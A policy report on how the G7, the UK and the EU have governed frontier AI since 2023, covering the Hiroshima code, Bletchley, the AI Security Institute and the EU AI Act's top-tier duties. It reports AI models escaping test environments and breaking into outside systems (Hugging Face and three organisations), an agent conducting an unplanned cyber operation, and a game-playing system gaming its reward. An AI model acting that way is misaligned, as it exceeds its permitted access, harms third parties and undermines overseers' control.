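The new version is also meant to attract smaller organisations. The OECD (2026) listed 55 that had promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. The list also included a preparatory school, the Paris public transport operator and the online clothes retailer Zalando. Their reports may help customers and passengers, but these three do not train the models that worried Amodei. Google and Anthropic, which had committed to the first round, were not on the list, though they could still submit reports later.

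On 2 October 2026 the OECD published answers from 31 organisations, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). That is 12 more than in the first publication, but well short of the number promised in May. Seven of the 31 were Japanese, the same number as in April 2025. A separate group of 69 countries and the EU supports the aims of the Hiroshima Process, so governments have joined much faster than AI developers have.

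### The G7's decisions in 2026

G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and named two kinds of misuse: "malicious cyber activities" and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. In their declaration, they praised the new reporting framework, promised talks on making risk assessments comparable, and called for a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks (G7, 2026). The declaration imposed no duties on developers.

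At their summit in Evian in June, the leaders focused on cyberattacks and finance. By then Mythos Preview had made the danger to banks' computer systems seem immediate. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information, in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). The statement's only paragraph on frontier AI does not mention biological weapons.

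A dispute over access to American models also influenced the talks. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice. The other members now had to worry about losing access to models they might need for defence, as well as about attackers using them. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences.

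At his closing G7 press conference, published as *G7* (2026), French president Emmanuel Macron said that frontier models needed better regulation to keep them from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cybersecurity. He announced plans for a group of democracies to set common standards. Canada wanted something more specific, and in September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told his G7 counterparts about a proposed "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7 code leaves that evaluation to developers and the outsiders they invite.

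The digital ministers met online on 20 October and discussed measures that developers could take before and after release. The French chair's statement listed a high-level group on frontier AI as one option for better coordination, but 春夏冬 notes that the ministers did not decide to set it up. *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, a report by the Jiji Press news agency, adds that they agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks and discussed how to report AI-assisted cyberattacks quickly. Intrusions at Japanese companies had recently risen sharply, and the misuse of AI was one suspected cause.

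The October statement also mentions unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, which the 2023 code had addressed only indirectly, in its item on models that copy themselves. But the ministers still proposed to work with developers on a voluntary basis. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", so a binding agreement that year is unlikely.

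## The UK's AI Safety Summit

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries and the EU agreed at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm. The UK, which had called the meeting, also set up the first government institute for testing such models, but three years later it has no law on them.

### The white paper of March 2023

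A week after the pause letter, British ministers published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a plan in which catastrophic misuse played almost no part. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force, and ministers planned neither a new AI law nor a new regulator. They expected to later require regulators to take account of the principles, but would drop the idea if the voluntary system worked.

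Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that rules should depend on how people use AI. Summarising an article with a chatbot carries different risks from taking medical advice from it. This approach works for ordinary uses, because a health regulator can supervise a medical chatbot, but it works badly for deliberate misuse. No regulator supervises a terrorist's conversations with a chatbot, and often only the company that made the model can stop them.

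Donelan mentioned national security in passing, between physical harm and mental health. She chose not to legislate because she thought an early law might place undue burdens on businesses.

### How safety became the priority

The Spring Budget that month had promised a taskforce to develop Britain's own abilities in foundation models, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. In April the government gave the taskforce £100 million, partly to make the country less dependent on foreign models.

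On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Six days later all three signed the statement on extinction. In June Sunak announced the summit and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that spring about a race towards "God-like" AI. In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. By October Sunak was saying that its £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety.

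The warnings therefore gave an existing programme a new purpose. The government also wanted Britain to keep leading the international conversation about AI rules, and its white paper had said in March that this required acting quickly.

Officials defined AI safety broadly in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), as the prevention of physical, psychological, economic and other harms. They then confined the summit itself mainly to two dangers from frontier AI. One was misuse, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks. The other was loss of control. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in the preparations, called these the two biggest potential risks for the world in *What does the future of AI look like?*

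On loss of control, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found many cases in which an AI system met the literal terms of its goal but did not do what its designers intended. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. But Hadshar found no public example of a system seeking power in pursuit of a goal its designers had not intended, and she called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". None of the six researchers she interviewed was a sceptic, so her review is unlikely to have understated the danger.

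### The assessments of October 2023

The government published a discussion paper and two annexes on 25 October, a week before the summit. The discussion paper and the first annex carried notices that they did not represent government policy. The second annex drew partly on intelligence assessments.

The discussion paper's outside reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI. The UK government judged in the paper that existing models had only a limited effect on biological and chemical security. It saw more danger where suppliers of biological and chemical materials already had weak controls, and in specialised protein-design tools, which chatbots could make easier to use. It did not know whether AI would help cyberattackers or defenders more in the long run. It thought defenders might fall behind in the short run, because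 finding and repairing flaws might require much better models than attackers needed.

The intelligence-based annex covered the period to 2025. In it, the UK government defined words such as "unlikely" as ranges of probability, so some of its forecasts are unusually easy to check.

| Forecast for the period to 2025 | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will let less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certain | 95–100% |
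| The need for physical supplies will still hold back terrorists who want to use AI in sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Threats that nobody has anticipated will emerge | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

The last two forecasts hold up well. People still chose the targets in the 2025 espionage case that Anthropic reported, and open-weight models still lagged behind closed ones. The forecast about less skilled attackers is harder to confirm, although the analysts were nearly certain of it. The FBI's alert about ARTEX came too late to count as evidence.

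The analysts expected AI mainly to amplify existing risks, and rated digital dangers such as hacking and fraud as both the most likely and the most harmful. Help with weapons came last in their list of six significant risks. They wrote that people could use AI to gather knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, but would still need components, equipment and practical skill. They added that these barriers had been falling and that AI "could accelerate this trend", but did not estimate how likely that was.

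The first annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), addressed the risk of human extinction. After consulting more than 50 experts, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to develop faster than people could contain them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Being unable to rule out a threat is a low standard, and the finding gives ministers little help in deciding how much effort to devote to it.

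The office also cautioned that many predictions of imminent human-level AI came from people with a commercial interest in it, while independent experts usually could not inspect the models. The experts' estimates of when human-level AI would first appear ranged from 2025 to never.

### Sunak's reasons for not legislating

In his speech the next day, Sunak began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons. A politician has good reason to start with the gravest example, but he did not mention that his own analysts considered cyberattacks more pressing.

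He then explained why such serious dangers did not yet call for a law:

1. Only the companies that develop AI models test their safety, and competition gives them an incentive to hurry.
2. Only governments can properly assess risks to national security.
3. Nobody can write sensible laws about something they do not yet fully understand.
4. The government should therefore learn to test models before it regulates them.

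He added that a presumption in favour of innovation was "a point of principle". This reason does not depend on evidence, so better tests would not necessarily remove it.

Step 3 is sound for some laws. Without measurements of how much AI models help people make biological weapons, nobody in 2023 could have set a legal limit on that help. But a law that only required companies to let the government test their models would not have needed those measurements.

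Sunak relied on goodwill instead, saying that the companies had already trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models". He had just complained that they were marking their own homework, yet they would still decide how much access the government got. Voluntary access was faster than legislation, since a bill could have taken a year or more. American companies also might have refused to deal with a country that made demands before it had any testers. The voluntary approach was a reasonable way to begin, but a weak basis for a permanent system.

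The government had reached the same conclusion in March, citing burdens on business. The new fears changed how it spent money and whom it invited to talk, but evidently not its position on legislation.

### What the Bletchley Declaration commits countries to

The UK, the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that agreed to the declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that frontier models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about intentional misuse and problems of control "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about disinformation.

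The warnings to the US Senate covered the same fields, but the declaration uses softer language and mentions neither weapons nor extinction. "Biotechnology" covers a laboratory accident as well as an attack, and the text gives no example of either.

The countries resolved to work together to identify and understand the risks, and to act on them "as appropriate". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, and each would develop its own policies according to risk. These policies might include testing tools, ways to measure models' abilities and more openness from companies. The countries also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024.

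No country promised to pass a law, test a particular model or stop a release. The declaration sets no threshold for danger and has no deadlines or inspectors. It assigns developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans, but leaves the details to them. It does not mention open-weight models, although a round table at the summit discussed how a dangerous one could never be withdrawn, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023).

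Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, thought the agreement was valuable because it showed more common ground than people usually assumed. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he added that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps. Six leading companies had published safety policies the week before, and he and his colleagues found that they lacked important details.

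On 2 November a smaller group, which did not include China, went a little further in another voluntary arrangement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on tests.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. This partly addressed Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern about detail. He had also hoped that governments would agree on international standards and monitoring, but they did not.

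### Objections to the summit's scope

Many campaigners thought the summit focused on the wrong harms and invited the wrong people. Just before it began, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups told Sunak in a letter that it had shut out the people most affected by AI. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* argued that the choice of topic also decides who gets attention and power. The article called the emphasis on frontier risks disappointing from a country with so much influence.

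Donelan replied that other international discussions had done no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch answered that plenty of well-funded organisations already worked on catastrophic risk, often with links to technology companies. Both could be right, since Donelan was talking about international discussions and AlgorithmWatch about research groups.

Officials also replied that other forums, including the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process, already dealt with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They said the summit had room for only about 100 participants, so the government held events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Some summit sessions would also cover the effects of frontier AI on society, such as election disruption and bias, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global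 responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

The answer about other forums has some merit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that officials saw a gap because the existing groups mostly dealt with other questions or consisted of rich countries. The G7 code, released the same week, covered privacy, copyright and disinformation.

At home, however, the government relied on the white paper, whose principles nobody had to follow. They offered little reassurance to a person whom a hiring program had unfairly rejected. But the summit did not divert legislation from present harms to future ones, because the government was not proposing a law for either.

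Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected instead to the word "frontier". He thought its shifting meaning let companies exclude their existing products from regulation. This was a good criticism of an industry group's definition, which covered only models that exceeded the best ones available. The British definition also covered the best existing models, but it still excluded less capable systems, including many that banks, employers and police forces already used.

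### The AI Safety Institute and its new name

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's findings about the risks would inform the country's regulatory framework. Sunak had promised it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

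This was a smaller change than the new name suggested, because misuse had been central since Bletchley and research on loss of control continued. But it ended the broad remit that Sunak had described and left the institute concentrating on the fears of 2023. Politics may explain the timing. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, and the Trump administration disliked the term "AI safety".

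The institute, known as AISI under both names, has since produced some of the best public evidence on cyberattacks. It is also much better funded than its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so its work depends on others' consent. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest American models. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law requiring access would have helped only partly, because an American company could not have obeyed both governments.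 But if the law had required companies to provide access before selling a model in Britain, it would have given the British government something to bargain with.

### The International AI Safety Reports

Sunak wanted a global panel of experts on AI, inspired by the one that assesses research on climate change. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Bengio became its chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. AISI staff run the project.

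Bengio and the other writers have the final say over their AI safety reports, whereas governments approve the summaries of the main climate reports line by line. This lets the writers publish faster and without having to soften findings to satisfy a government, but it also means that no government has formally accepted the conclusions. The reports make no policy recommendations.

The International AI Safety Reports, which grew out of the summit, fulfil one of the commitments in the Bletchley Declaration, to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. They cover privacy, bias and jobs as well as weapons and loss of control, so their scope is broader than the summit's.

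### The promised bill

In its February 2024 reply to comments on the white paper, the UK government listed misuse and "autonomy risks" alongside harms to society. Ministers now accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but thought it was still too early to introduce it.

Labour won the election that July and promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, a March 2026 opinion article, complains that 20 months later there was still no bill or consultation.

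Labour originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit models such as those behind ChatGPT to AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025. The bill would have fixed the main weakness in Sunak's system, but the government postponed it to stay in step with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which tied the testing requirement to a bitter dispute between AI companies and musicians, including Elton John and Paul McCartney.

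Events in the summer of 2026 revived the subject. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had not deliberately broken out, but had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

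Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities. A developer could hardly test for that ability safely, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such a system. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, who had recently become prime minister, to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

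Narayan defended inaction by arguing that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. In remarks quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission mainly risk a civil lawsuit. Narayan's argument also fails to address the danger that worried Sobel, since a model trained in California can be used to attack a British hospital.

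By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He proposed changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, so that organisations might have to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Any duty to report might fall on the hospitals and power companies that AI agents attacked rather than on the companies that made the agents.

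In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had members from three parties, agreed that voluntary cooperation was no longer enough. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm and of any legal power to obtain access to models. The MPs cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. They also wanted stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, which the Bletchley declaration did not address.

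The select committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and for a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense because companies may share less with a tester that can also punish them.

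So far the government has been more willing to spend than to legislate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, along with a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Three years after Bletchley, these measures are the clearest effect of the biological warning on British policy.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He relied on a briefing from AISI's directors, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Cyberattacks added to the pressure. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks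 in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Burnham's main concern was loss of control, which Sunak had called the least likely danger, but his remedies were still close to Sunak's. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a "Manchester Compact" that Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree in 2027, when Britain leads the group. Under it, people would stay in control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and bad actors would not get hold of the technology. In the meantime, he asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with testing. He promised to pass the cyber security bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, but announced no bill on frontier models.

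## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Five weeks after the Bletchley summit, EU negotiators agreed on binding rules for the most capable AI models. The law's list of these models' dangers comes almost word for word from the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration, but many of the duties have older and more ordinary origins.

### A bill built on uses

Gstrein and colleagues point out that general-purpose models did not fit easily into the four risk levels of the Commission's 2021 proposal, which set duties according to how a system was used. The same model could be used for tasks the proposal classed as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and for lower-risk ones, such as filtering spam.

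Dividing responsibility between companies was also a problem. Under the bill, if a small company built a hiring tool on a large developer's model, the small company would have to vouch for the tool's data and accuracy, although only the developer knew how it had trained the model. The developer might have no obligations, because it had not sold a hiring tool.

Member states noticed this before the warnings of 2023. The Council, which represents their governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from the following November, the position included an article on general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Twenty-seven governments could hardly have agreed on that article in six days, so work on it must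 have begun before ChatGPT's release.

### From Parliament's draft to the December deal

On 14 June 2023 Parliament went further, with rules for foundation models themselves, whether or not anyone had built a product on them. Gstrein and colleagues describe Parliament's aims as finding risks early, testing models more and documenting them better. Their examples of risks are biased language, unpredictable performance, weak cybersecurity and decisions that nobody can explain; they do not list biological weapons.

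Talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission began the same day. During the autumn, negotiators moved towards two tiers of rules, with light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most capable. In November the talks nearly collapsed. Governments asked to exempt foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of rules, the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported.

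Their position was consistent with the original bill, which based duties on how AI was used. But it would have left the small company in the hiring example relying on the developer's goodwill.

The text then changed quickly. The table compares the Council's November note with two later drafts. One is the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name is dated 6 December, the day the final talks began. The other is the agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

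| | 28 November | 6 December | 26 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the top tier | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Separate threshold for reach | 10,000 registered business users | None | None |
| Who must evaluate models | Developers of all general-purpose models | Developers in the top tier | Developers in the top tier |
| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Described in documents, where applicable | A duty for the top tier | A duty for the top tier |
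| List of dangers such as weapons | Not in the annex on these models | Yes | Yes |

Negotiators settled the rules for models after about 22 hours of talks and the rest of the law on 8 December. Agence Europe thought Parliament's approach had prevailed. The governments also gained something, because developers could still comply with the law by following codes and did not have to evaluate less capable models.

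### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act reserves its heavier duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach that number in

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days.

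The same chips would need more than nine months to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took far less computation than that, but about four times the European threshold.

The threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations was a compromise between Parliament, which had first wanted a lower number, and the Council, which wanted 10²⁶, the figure in Biden's order. The Council's November draft also defined a floating-point operation in the same words the White House had used four weeks earlier, so its drafters had almost certainly read the order. The agreed text justifies using compute as an approximation of a model's abilities, but does not identify 10²⁵ as the point where models become dangerous.

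The count includes computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data before release, so developers can't stay under the threshold by leaving those steps out. It excludes the extra computing that newer models do when they answer a question.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Training on this scale takes a lot of planning, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject this argument.

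The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This power is a sensible answer to the weakness of compute as a measure, but it works only if the Commission or the panel notices the model.

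The Commission has to keep the threshold up to date. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The definition favours raising it, because it compares each model with the most advanced models of its time. This suits a rule about frontier models better than a rule about weapons, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it might no longer be among the most advanced.

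### What developers in the top tier must do

The agreed text gives these developers four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft, leaks and intrusion.

The EU AI Act requires companies to run safety tests and act on the risks they find, whereas Biden's order required them to report the tests they had chosen to run. Companies do not need official approval before releasing a model, and the Act sets no level of risk at which they must hold one back.

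Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The agreed text notes that compliance may be harder after an open-source release.

The law's scope has gaps that matter for catastrophic misuse. It excludes national security, which the EU leaves to its member states. The November draft had included "risks to national security" in its definition of systemic risk, but by 6 December the wording had changed to "public security". The agreed text also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. If such a model escaped its test environment and attacked someone's network, its developer might not have to report the attack to the Commission.

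### The list of dangers in Recital 110

A recital is a paragraph that comes before the articles of an EU law and explains their purpose. It imposes no duties, but officials and courts use it to interpret the articles. Recital 110 (60m in the January draft) begins with broad harms such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content. It then lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". The recital does not name those approaches, but they are easy to recognise.

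| Recital 110, as drafted in January 2024 | US order's definition of a dangerous model | G7 code's list of risks | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control" | Evasion of human control by deception | Not listed | Same phrase |
| CBRN: lower "barriers to entry" for weapons | Lower barrier "for non-experts" | Nearly the same words | "Biotechnology" |
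| "Vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Automated discovery and exploitation | Same phrase | "Cybersecurity" |
| Control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | Not listed | Same phrase | Not mentioned |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Not listed | Same phrase | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Not listed | Nearly the same words | Bias, in general terms |
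| Disinformation, privacy, threats to democratic values | Not listed | Nearly the same words | Disinformation and privacy |
| A chain reaction that could affect "an entire city" | Not listed | Same phrase | Not mentioned |

The recital's list opens with a phrase from the UK government's summit and continues with the seven risks in the G7 code, in the same order. The G7 leaders wrote of weapons "development, design acquisition, or use", without a comma after "design", and both EU drafts omit the same comma. This shared error is stronger evidence of copying than the shared concern about biological weapons, which two groups of officials could have reached independently.

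The comma appears in an older text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the promises American companies made that July. The phrases about weapons and hacking therefore began in those voluntary promises in Washington, passed through the G7 and ended up in the explanation of a European law. The US order of October contributed little to the list directly. Its wording on weapons and hacking differs, and the list omits a danger named in the order, that models might deceive their operators.

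EU drafters also dropped the G7's specific mention of "non-state actors", which removed an emphasis on groups such as terrorists but left the scope the same. More importantly, they removed the reminder that hacking skills have defensive uses. A developer can still release a model that finds software flaws, but the recital gives the developer less support than the G7 code does for arguing that the benefits to defenders justify the risk.

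The EU took part in both the G7 talks and the Bletchley summit, so it was partly citing itself when it referred to "international approaches", a phrase that suggests agreement among several independent bodies. The repetition shows that governments were willing to accept the list, but it adds no evidence about how likely any of the dangers are. The list does not include extinction, which von der Leyen had raised in September.

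### When the list entered the text

The list was probably added in the eight days between the November annex, which doesn't include it, and the draft of 6 December, which does. That was about a month after the G7 and Bletchley documents came out, which fits the evidence of copying.

The drafts cannot prove when the list was added, however, because the December text was a later version in a series and an earlier version may already have included it. Some recitals in the November note were also still unwritten, so officials may already have had the list but not included it. The drafts also do not record who proposed the list or whether anyone objected.

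The November draft already required developers in the top tier to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure their models, and the later list of dangers added a new reason for these duties. Red-teaming and reporting energy consumption became duties for the top tier in the same interval as the list. Energy use is not among the listed dangers, and red-teaming also finds bias and other faults, so neither duty proves that the list led to stricter rules.

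### Other reasons for the rules

ChatGPT's popularity best explains the timing. It drew public attention to a technical gap in the bill, and legislators could not credibly pass an AI law in 2024 that did not clearly address the AI so many people were using.

Fairness between companies explains much of the lower tier. In the November note, the Council said that its own article and Parliament's both aimed to share responsibility more fairly between the companies that develop models and those that build on them. For this reason, which is unrelated to fears about weapons, every developer of a general-purpose model must give its business customers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with the law themselves.

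Under separate copyright rules, developers must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of what they trained their models on. The agreed text applies these duties wherever the training took place, so that no company gains a competitive advantage in Europe by following weaker copyright rules elsewhere. Open-source developers have to comply too.

Industrial policy mostly favoured lighter rules. France, home of the model developer Mistral, kept up its objections after the December deal. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), the French government thought the copyright summary too broad and the compute threshold too low. A higher threshold would have let European developers train models with more compute before the heavier duties applied. France had given way by 2 February.

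The EU also had a precedent in its Digital Services Act, which already made very large online platforms assess "systemic risks", including those from misuse. The November draft explained how the two laws would apply together when a platform used an AI model. The draft's threshold of 10,000 business users followed the same idea that wide reach makes a service risky.

These motives would probably have produced rules for general-purpose models even if no one had warned about biological weapons. They explain the top tier less well. Protecting a model from theft does not benefit authors, and a company that sells hiring software does not need to know whether the underlying model can find flaws in a power station's computers. Fear of misuse is the most likely reason for requiring security against leaks and for denying the most capable models the open-source exemption. But a general worry about powerful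 and poorly understood technology could have led to the same provisions, and the November draft expressed that worry when it mentioned outputs that developers might not foresee.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

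The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three were prominent fears in 2023. Bias and privacy, which Recital 110 mentions, are not among the four, although signatories must also look for other risks. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are therefore more prominent in the code than in the law, where they are part of a long list in a recital.

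Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, therefore accepted a code that supports rules the French government had resisted.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

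This gives the Commission a legal right to test models, which the British select committee wanted for Britain. So far the Commission has preferred technical discussions with developers, which its AI Office, the supervisor of these models, has held since 2025. The Commission said that discussions would remain its first choice and that most of the relevant developers had signed the code. Discussion is a reasonable way to learn how companies test for dangers that nobody measures well, but the results depend on whether the companies believe that the office would use its stronger powers.

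Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, pointed out that the Commission gained these powers shortly after the first reported case of an AI agent unexpectedly conducting a cyber operation on its own. Such an operation is close to what the recital describes, though the exclusion for models still in development could matter in such cases.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The postponement did not apply to general-purpose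 models, and the Commission's powers over their developers began on schedule.

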